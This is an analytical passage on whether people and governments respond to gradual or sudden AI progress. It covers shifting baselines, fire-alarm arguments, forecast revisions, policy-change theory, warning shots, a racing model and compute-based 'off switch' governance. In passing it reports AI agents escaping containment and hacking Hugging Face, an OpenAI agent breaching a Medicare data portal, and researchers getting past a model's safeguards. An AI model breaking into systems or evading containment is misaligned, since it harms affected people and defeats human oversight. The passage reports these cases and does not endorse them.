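People who mistake a steady trend for a sudden break may conclude that the next advance will be equally unpredictable and stop watching the trend. The experiments measured how serious people thought a change was, but did not test whether anyone would do anything about it.

### Getting used to each new level

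People may also notice a change and then come to regard its result as normal. Environmental researchers call this "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as the standard, so it underestimates how much the environment has deteriorated. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. Older people held a higher standard than younger people in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures they could classify this way. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest fishers did.

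The review counts only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical reliability. About four-fifths of the measures concern fishers, farmers and others who work directly with natural resources. Some studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

Shifting baselines of this kind don't describe AI well so far. They take decades, because people who remember the old conditions have to be replaced by people who don't, and nearly everyone who can vote in 2027 will remember life before ChatGPT. Baselines can shift sooner within institutions, because staff change jobs. For example, an official who joined a technology ministry in 2026 has never had to deal with a model that couldn't write software.

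AI provides better examples of people raising their own standards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that some twenty years ago, sceptics in the field expected plenty of warning signs before an AI takeover, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. They said that would be the time to panic. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an OpenAI model, building on human work, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which carries a million-dollar prize. Aaronson complains that many people responded that of course AI could do these things, then named some new feat that would really change their minds. He says he is only applying the sceptics' old test to the new facts, and he now believes that Yudkowsky was right about the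 importance of AI.

People sometimes have good reason to raise the standard. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2017, the first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play excellent chess without general intelligence. A milestone is therefore weaker evidence after AI reaches it than it seemed beforehand. But weak evidence accumulates, and the rule for combining it is simple:

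**New odds = old odds × (chance of the milestone if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)**

Suppose a minister sees a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will transform the world within a decade. Three milestones follow, and the minister considers each three times as likely if that transformation is coming as if it isn't. If the milestones are separate pieces of evidence, the first raises the chance to 25% (odds of 3 to 9), the second to 50% and the third to 75%. A minister who explains each one away as it comes will still be at 10%, even if every excuse sounded reasonable.

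### Private worry and common knowledge

Everyone in a government could make that calculation privately and still do nothing. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups. Only one of the ten students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported the smoke, though that is a small sample.

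Yudkowsky, who based a well-known 2017 argument on this experiment, thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky. Each tried to appear calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. Grace (2021) notes in a reply to Yudkowsky that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people in relaxed company often fail to recognize a danger. The difference matters because people who are embarrassed need to know that others are worried too, while people who have misjudged the danger need better information.

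Embarrassment is a problem of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose three ministers each read the same confidential report and decide that AI has become dangerous. Each would support an expensive new law, but only if sure that the other two would too. None of them knows that the others have seen the report, so nobody proposes the law. If an official then reads the report aloud to all three together, they learn nothing new about AI, but each now knows what the others know, and they can act together.

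Yudkowsky believes that fire alarms help people act together. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so they can all leave without looking foolish. He argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI.

Yudkowsky argues that even the people building a technology often can't tell how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know still less. When a panel of prominent AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage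 within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly suggested putting away the dishes and scoring 80 or 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

Yudkowsky also expects every sign short of AGI to be open to dispute, because any milestone might turn out to have been easier than it looked. Some sceptical researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, others when AI impressed them in conversation. He expects those signs to come too late, and concludes that people should act on ambiguous evidence, since they will never get anything clearer.

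His historical examples are selective, as he partly concedes, because people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples are good evidence that experts can be surprised, but weaker evidence that experts usually are.

Grace, who had worked on AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, doubts that people respond even to fires the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly hoped to finish their meals. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, but it is enough to show that an alarm doesn't reliably make people leave. Grace suggests that an alarm may still help by giving a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement.

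Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people react too slowly, but expects it to delay action rather than prevent it. As evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few brave people speak early, which makes speaking less embarrassing for the rest. For example, people stopped believing that the Earth was flat without needing an alarm.

The value of gradual progress depends heavily on who is right. If Yudkowsky is, people could be as passive after several years of steadily worsening evidence as they were at the start, whereas on Grace's account those years give concern time to spread, and a sudden breakthrough would take that time away. But concern might still spread too slowly, and Grace admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

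A simple model that sociologists use for crowds shows how concern can build up for years without any visible effect. Suppose ten legislators are equally worried about AI but differ in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. The first will speak out alone, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. As soon as the first speaks, all the others follow. Now suppose the second legislator is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first speaks and nobody follows, although the other nine legislators have not changed. If a little more evidence then makes the second legislator slightly bolder, the other nine will speak out at once. An observer would see little happen for a long time, then a sudden change, and would probably attribute it to that week's events.

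### Whether ChatGPT was an alarm

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 looks like the best early candidate for an alarm. It spread so quickly that people could safely assume their colleagues and representatives had at least heard of it. It also seemed clever in conversation, and so came close to passing one of the tests Yudkowsky attributed to sceptical researchers. In 2023 researchers and heads of AI companies signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few people in their position would have signed it five years earlier.

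ChatGPT made it common knowledge that a computer could hold a conversation, but not that AI was improving quickly or might become dangerous. The muted reaction to o3 two years later shows how few people were following AI progress. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that until September 2026 the mainstream had largely dismissed the risk of extinction as a fantasy, despite years of increasingly ominous talk. People know to leave a building when a fire alarm sounds because they have practiced it in drills since childhood, but they had not agreed beforehand on what to do when a chatbot became popular.

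### The resignation of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The post received 159 million views. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

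Other researchers had resigned over safety before, without much effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that this announcement looked fairly ordinary, but that the Hugging Face break-in and the Navier–Stokes result had already made many people outside the industry uneasy. The model of the ten legislators would predict this, since each earlier event made people slightly readier to speak and the resignation then prompted them to do so. The messenger may have mattered too, because someone who has just given up a job at an AI company is harder to suspect of exaggerating the danger. Newton points out that people can reasonably suspect the companies themselves of exaggerating it as a form of marketing or to shape regulation in their own favour.

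Like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, Coxon's resignation was weak evidence about what AI will do, but so many people saw the post that they could mention extinction at work without having to explain themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #81* that heads of AI companies called for a slowdown around the same time, which drew still more attention. So nobody can say how much of the surge Coxon caused.

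In a poll later that month, 64% of 2,140 American adults thought that AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The report gives no earlier figures, so the poll can't show whether the resignation changed anyone's mind. It does show that most of the public can become uneasy about the speed of AI before AI has surpassed people at everything, which is evidence against the idea that slow change always goes unnoticed.

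But the public did not agree on who should act. 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician would have learned from the poll that it was safe to express concern, but not which measures voters would support.

Common knowledge also can't help people who have no wish to act even when others do. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work. *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day after the statement came out, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, a record for such a sale. Investors may have believed the warning and still bought, since one who stayed away would have given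 up any profit and made almost no difference to the total. The three ministers needed only to know that the others were willing, because each preferred to act if the rest did. An investor may prefer to buy regardless of what the others do, in which case shared knowledge wouldn't change the decision.

The events of September count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument, that people can never talk about imminent AGI without fear of looking foolish. They fit Grace's account better, since evidence accumulated for years and then somebody took a personal risk. But Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, and several well-informed forecasters now think superhuman AI is close. If those forecasters are right, the alarm came perhaps only a year or two before superhuman AI.

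### Forecasters who changed their minds in November

Professional forecasters are a harder test of whether people notice gradual progress, because noticing it is their job. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has regularly published revised forecasts, so anyone can check how it responded to the evidence.

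*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which brought forward their forecasts of when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI's programming skills had improved faster than expected. In August, the same three forecasters reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had hardly changed.

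Twelve weeks later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their most important reason for the change was METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

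The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change three days later. Earlier in the year, he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He relies on METR's assessment too, so the two revisions are not independent evidence. But he was also impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

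Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks they came late. In his view, people were largely making up for their earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks why anyone needed three people from METR to confirm it.

A forecaster can change their mind abruptly without having been careless before. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect, before every roll, to need twenty more on average, and that estimate drops to zero when the 1 appears. A forecaster waiting for a sudden breakthrough is in much the same position. When progress is steady, a forecaster who can see all of it should revise their estimate often, by small amounts and in both directions. If they can predict the direction of the next revision, they should already have made it. The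 AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier in April, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. Three moves in the same direction look a little suspicious, but they would happen by chance one time in four.

For the AI Futures Project, much of the evidence really was new. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's report that the researchers who used AI agents most went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of agent work a day over the summer. Both companies published these figures in September, so the AI Futures Project could not have used them in August. Its forecasters were also coming off a year in which AI had fallen behind their own scenario. But their model was plainly wrong too, since even its most aggressive version gave such a large speed-up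 a very low probability.

Mowshowitz's criticism is fairer when applied to people who ignored the companies' figures from September until METR reported in November. Even they had an excuse, because companies that sell AI benefit when people think it is improving quickly, and METR had less reason to exaggerate. The criticism applies best to Patel's argument from mathematics. Each step from simple addition to the Millennium Prize problem was public when it happened, and someone who had weighed each one at the time would have had to change their mind less in November.

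Progress inside the companies may therefore have been much smoother than the change in forecasts, because outsiders learned about many months of progress from a few reports published between September and November.

Forecasters can also overreact together, just as the students in the smoke-filled room underreacted together. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a realistic possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

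In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI all day in what they call a real job says they see no sign there of what the forecasters describe. Patel has long argued that today's models are less productive than they seem because they lack basic abilities to learn, and doesn't think current systems can simply take over all office work. The reader may well be right about that job, but the forecasts depend on how well AI does AI research, which few people ever see.

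The experts still disagreed after November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agree that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan, but Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

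## How governments respond to steady trends and to shocks

By November 2026, much of the American public and several well-known forecasters were alarmed about the speed of AI progress. Public alarm does not automatically lead to new laws, because legislators have hundreds of other problems and many sound proposals get nowhere for years. Political scientists have long studied why policy can stay the same for a decade and then change within months. Their findings give some idea of how governments would respond to gradual and sudden progress in AI.

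### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term "punctuated equilibrium", borrowed from evolutionary biology, for long periods of small policy changes interrupted by large ones. Specialists in each department can make small adjustments to thousands of policies every year. A large change requires the attention of a president, a minister or party leaders, who can follow only a few issues at a time. It must then get past every committee, court and coalition partner able to block it. Pressure for change therefore builds with little visible effect until it is strong enough to overcome the resistance. In decades of US federal budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict.

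Suppose the gap between a problem and the policy meant to deal with it widens by one point a month, and a government acts only when the gap reaches ten points. It will do nothing for ten months and then make ten months' worth of changes at once. If an accident adds four points in the sixth month, the government will act that month. Newspapers will attribute the response to the accident, although the steady trend accounted for six of the ten points.

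The same government has more trouble with a problem that grows exponentially. If the problem starts at one point and doubles every six months, the first ten-point gap takes almost 21 months to open. Even if the government closes that gap completely, the second opens in 5.6 months, the third in 3.4 and the fourth in 2.4. A legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law would fall behind after the first gap.

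Thomas Birkland studied such accidents, which he calls "focusing events". They are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials, so officials can't deal with them quietly. The US Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil-spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed one within 17 months. Even with a televised disaster and draft bills already in circulation, the law took about as long as the 18-month one in the earlier examples.

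John Kingdon argued that a large policy change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable solution is available and the political mood is right, all at the same time. These opportunities pass quickly, so advocates spend years preparing proposals and waiting for a problem to attach them to, and officials in a hurry take whatever is ready. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it drew heavily on surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years.

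On this account, a steady AI trend would give officials time but no deadline. In the example with 24 months of warning and a law that takes 18 months, they can wait six months and still finish in time, but no event marks the end of those six months, so each further month of delay looks harmless. A sudden breakthrough or a disaster would create a deadline and draw public attention, but it would leave no time to draft anything new. That favours whatever a president or minister can do alone under existing powers.

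Governments sometimes act without a shock. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The act came into force 39 months later, in August 2024, with many of its obligations due to apply later still. Those 39 months would be 15 months too long in the same example. During that time, negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had left out.

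*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) connects such delays to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its risks well enough to regulate it, and by the time the risks are clear, it has spread too far to regulate easily. The EU tried to escape the dilemma by writing rules broad enough to fit future systems. The 29 European experts surveyed for the paper in mid-2024 widely agreed that such rules will last only if authorities enforce them, and that their exact scope and technical detail matter less. The experts also tended to think the policies they most wanted were among the less likely ones. Within about a year of the AI Act coming into force, the Commission was proposing to loosen the EU's digital rules because of international competition.

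### What a warning shot would have to do

Some people expect an AI accident to prompt government action, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that favours an immediate halt to building more capable AI, lists the conditions for such an event to have this effect. It must be plausible and happen while prevention is still possible. It must also be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, not more, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready.

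Many alarming events would fail one of these tests. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never connect it to AI; they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they did, governments might respond by using more AI to design vaccines. According to the post, COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

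Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but people may get used to them as they slowly become more common and more severe. Disruption to daily life seems to draw more attention than technical sophistication. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline didn't reach the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues at American petrol stations and led the White House to get involved. In war, a country that sees AI-guided drones defeat a larger force will probably want better drones.

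The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. If an event had an 80% chance of passing each of the eight tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all eight only about 17% of the time. But gradual progress may produce many such events, and ten of them would give about an 84% chance that at least one passed. That estimate is too high if each event makes the next less surprising. The post also sets a high standard, because it counts a response as a success only if it restrains AI development. A government that responded to a cyberattack by protecting its water supply would fall short of that standard, even though it would be better prepared for the next attack.

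To learn from a failure, people also need to understand what caused it. "Will there be warning shots?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, so a government that demanded a remedy after an accident might not get one that worked.

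### A race in which a bigger disaster deters nobody

A more radical objection is that developers would keep racing even if a warning shot convinced them that AI was far more dangerous than they had thought. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, who must each decide whether to deploy AGI first. In the model, V is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each side, I the cost of the investment, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second:

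**Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D**

A catastrophe would hurt the follower just as much as the leader, so the disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out when a rival chooses between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

In this example with invented numbers, the investment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before deployment makes sense by three different standards.

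| Standard | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two sides together expect to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If AGI is worth 30 and a disaster does 100 in harm, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20. Each side would therefore rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy first. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a disaster widens the region from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–62.5 but doesn't make either side more reluctant to go first. A warning shot that only persuades people that a disaster would be worse than they had thought therefore does not slow the race.

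The result assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, neither loses anything, which is better than losing 6 or 20. Within the suicide region, each side would prefer to wait if it were sure the other would too, so a bigger disaster does matter to rivals who can trust or check each other. When AGI is worth 50, deploying it brings the leader an expected gain of 10 if the harm from a disaster is 100, and an expected loss of 10 if the harm is 200. Each side would be tempted to break an agreement to stop if the harm were 100, but would keep it at 200 as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so a warning shot could make such an agreement last.

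Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, while the players in his are already racing. His assumption is a fair description of 2026, but it means that the starting point determines the outcome. Tan also finds that reliable monitoring would let the leader slow down, but only until a rival saw that it was about to lose and rushed out an unsafe system.

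A warning shot might also change π, the chance of safety. An accident usually shows that AI is more likely to fail, as well as how bad a failure can be. The chance of safety does not cancel out, so if it falls from 80% to 50%, the first threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and two rivals who would have raced for AGI worth 15 now hold back. The effect reverses if each side believes that only the other is careless. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 100, and a developer puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 60%. By going first, it expects to avoid a loss of 20. That is more than the investment costs, so it would deploy even if AGI were worthless, and the prospect of a worse disaster would make it hurry more.

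Governments can change the payoffs. In the example, a penalty of 200 that fell only on a leader whose AGI proved unsafe would raise the first threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit both sides together. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of AGI's value would have the same effect. Tan wants developers to hand over the penalty money before they deploy. He admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would help somewhat. He accepts that a warning shot can matter if it is severe enough to make governments impose such measures.

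The model does not include voters, but some people expect them to stop further scaling after a serious accident, whatever the developers want. Something similar happened to nuclear power in Germany, which extended the lives of its reactors in late 2010, a few months before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. By the end of June, its parliament had voted to close them all by 2022, although they were no more dangerous than before. AI companies are exposed to the same kind of reaction because they need huge data centres, electricity and local permits. But China, which also stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima, started again the following year. And Germany did not think that giving up nuclear power would let another country dominate the world. A government that thought a rival was about to win the AI race would find it harder to sustain a ban on training larger models.

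### What governments did in 2026

The official actions of 2026 allow a rough test of whether governments respond to trends or to events.

| Date | Action | Apparent trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on reviewing frontier models | Skill of Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, made public in April | About two months |
| 12 June | US export-control order against two Anthropic models | Report of a way around one model's safeguards | Days after the models' launch |
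| 26 June | OpenAI limits release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request | Worry about hacking | None: the limits applied from release |
| Summer, confirmed in October | Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Apparently safety incidents | Probably weeks or months |
| September to November | Australia condemns OpenAI and plans tighter rules | Breach of a Medicare data portal in June | Three months to find out, then up to two |

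The executive order came closest to following a trend, because it dealt with a whole class of future models. According to *McDermott's New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, it gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI's hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary system for reviewing those models. But *ABC News' Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that officials had grown increasingly worried since Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so officials were reacting to a small jump as well as to steady progress.

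With no deadline, opponents had time to weaken President Donald Trump's executive order on AI. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as not wanting "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". By the time he signed the order on 2 June, the government's review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both the May draft and the final text ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute.

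Ten days later the administration acted much more forcefully. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software flaws, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more powerful sibling, Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved.

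*Transformer's Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the ban arbitrary because officials had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. They were also using export law for a purpose it was not designed for. The timing explains much of this, since the agencies' test was not due until August and export controls were the only compulsory power available. Kingdon's theory would predict this response from officials who face a shock before their own plan is ready. The ban also shows that a government can respond within days if it already has a power it can use, even a poorly suited one.

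The improvised measures and the planned one then seem to have merged. In late June OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers at first. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it, and calls it voluntary in name only. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the framework was still secret and that nobody outside knew for certain which models it covered. The Brennan Center (2026) had suggested in June that the chaotic ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and this proved mostly correct.

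The other two cases followed incidents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had begun its inquiry that summer. The agency relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Ministers started planning a response within two months of learning of the breach, after a three-month delay because nobody had told them about it.

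None of the five actions followed a trend alone. The events determined when governments acted and which powers they used, but the trend also mattered. An accident that widens a gap from six points to ten still depends on the first six, and a weaker model with faulty safeguards would hardly have led the Commerce Department to use export controls.

### The election and the president

A steady trend gives politicians no deadline to respond, but elections make candidates take positions by a fixed date. In the US midterms of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found little sign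 that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer still considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, because campaign groups that favoured safety had done well and industry-backed groups had done poorly.

The chance to legislate may have come too late. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, but if Congress started work in January 2027 and took 18 months, its law would not come into force until July 2028. Congress would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

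Trump's public position changed several times that autumn. On 14 September, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction a common topic, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

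AI's abilities did not change direction in those ten weeks, so the statements are more likely to reflect public concern and the election than any measure of progress. They show how quickly a shock can change what a leader says. Advocates of a law hurry to pass it while attention lasts because a politician who accepts guardrails one month may oppose them the next.

Governments may get several opportunities to act. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that advanced AI could bring a series of transformative changes to society instead of one. But officials would have to use each opportunity while still dealing with the previous upheaval.

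### How steady progress can remove the means of restraint

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett argues that governments that wait for a better opportunity to act may no longer be able to act when it comes. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), he and Aaron Scher called for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop AI development if they chose to. *The Closing Window* examines what could make such a switch impossible to build.

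Barnett's switch would work by controlling computing power. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, track every new chip, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each country would let its rivals check that it was complying. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of the chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres. Such an agreement has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

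Ordinary progress makes the switch harder to build every year. Estimates suggest that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can't reliably find groups of fewer than 100. The number of chips required would have to fall a thousandfold before anyone could train the model in secret, which would take a little over six years at the slow rate and about 20 months at the fast rate. Because the decline is smooth, no event marks the point when inspections stop being reliable.

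Chips also spread to more countries, some through smuggling, and developers get better at training one model across many small sites. Businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, and investors fund data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, so restraint becomes more disruptive and meets more opposition. Barnett rates five of the 15 developments he examines as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and only four as reversible. Those almost impossible to reverse include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The reversible ones include states' refusal to allow inspections and the political influence of AI companies.

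A trained model is hard to get rid of because it is only data. The largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on a cheap portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Training may need tens of thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model, so governments would have to monitor far more chips to prevent its use. It is therefore easiest to stop a dangerous model before it exists, but the most convincing evidence of danger comes only afterwards.

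The problem is harder still if a developer publishes such a model's weights. *Axios' What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models and depends on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese laboratories are unlikely to offer. The government could switch off Fable 5 within days because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not have done so with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

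Barnett concludes that governments should act before they are sure they need to, because nobody knows where the points of no return lie. In this paper he recommends location trackers in new chips, tighter controls on chip-making equipment, research into monitoring, compulsory reports from developers, and talks with China, but he does not propose an immediate halt. These measures would be a fairly small burden compared with a halt, though inspectors and always-on trackers would give governments new powers over companies and over one another.

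The argument is strongest against the belief that more time is always better. The speed at which the window is closing is less certain, because estimates differ by a factor of 20. Defences may also improve while training gets cheaper, so that a model that would be catastrophic today does less harm by the time small groups can build it. Sudden progress carries the same danger, since a discovery that let a few dozen chips do the work of 100,000 could close the window in a day. Gradual progress leaves it open for a while, but this helps only governments that use the time to build the switch.

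### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

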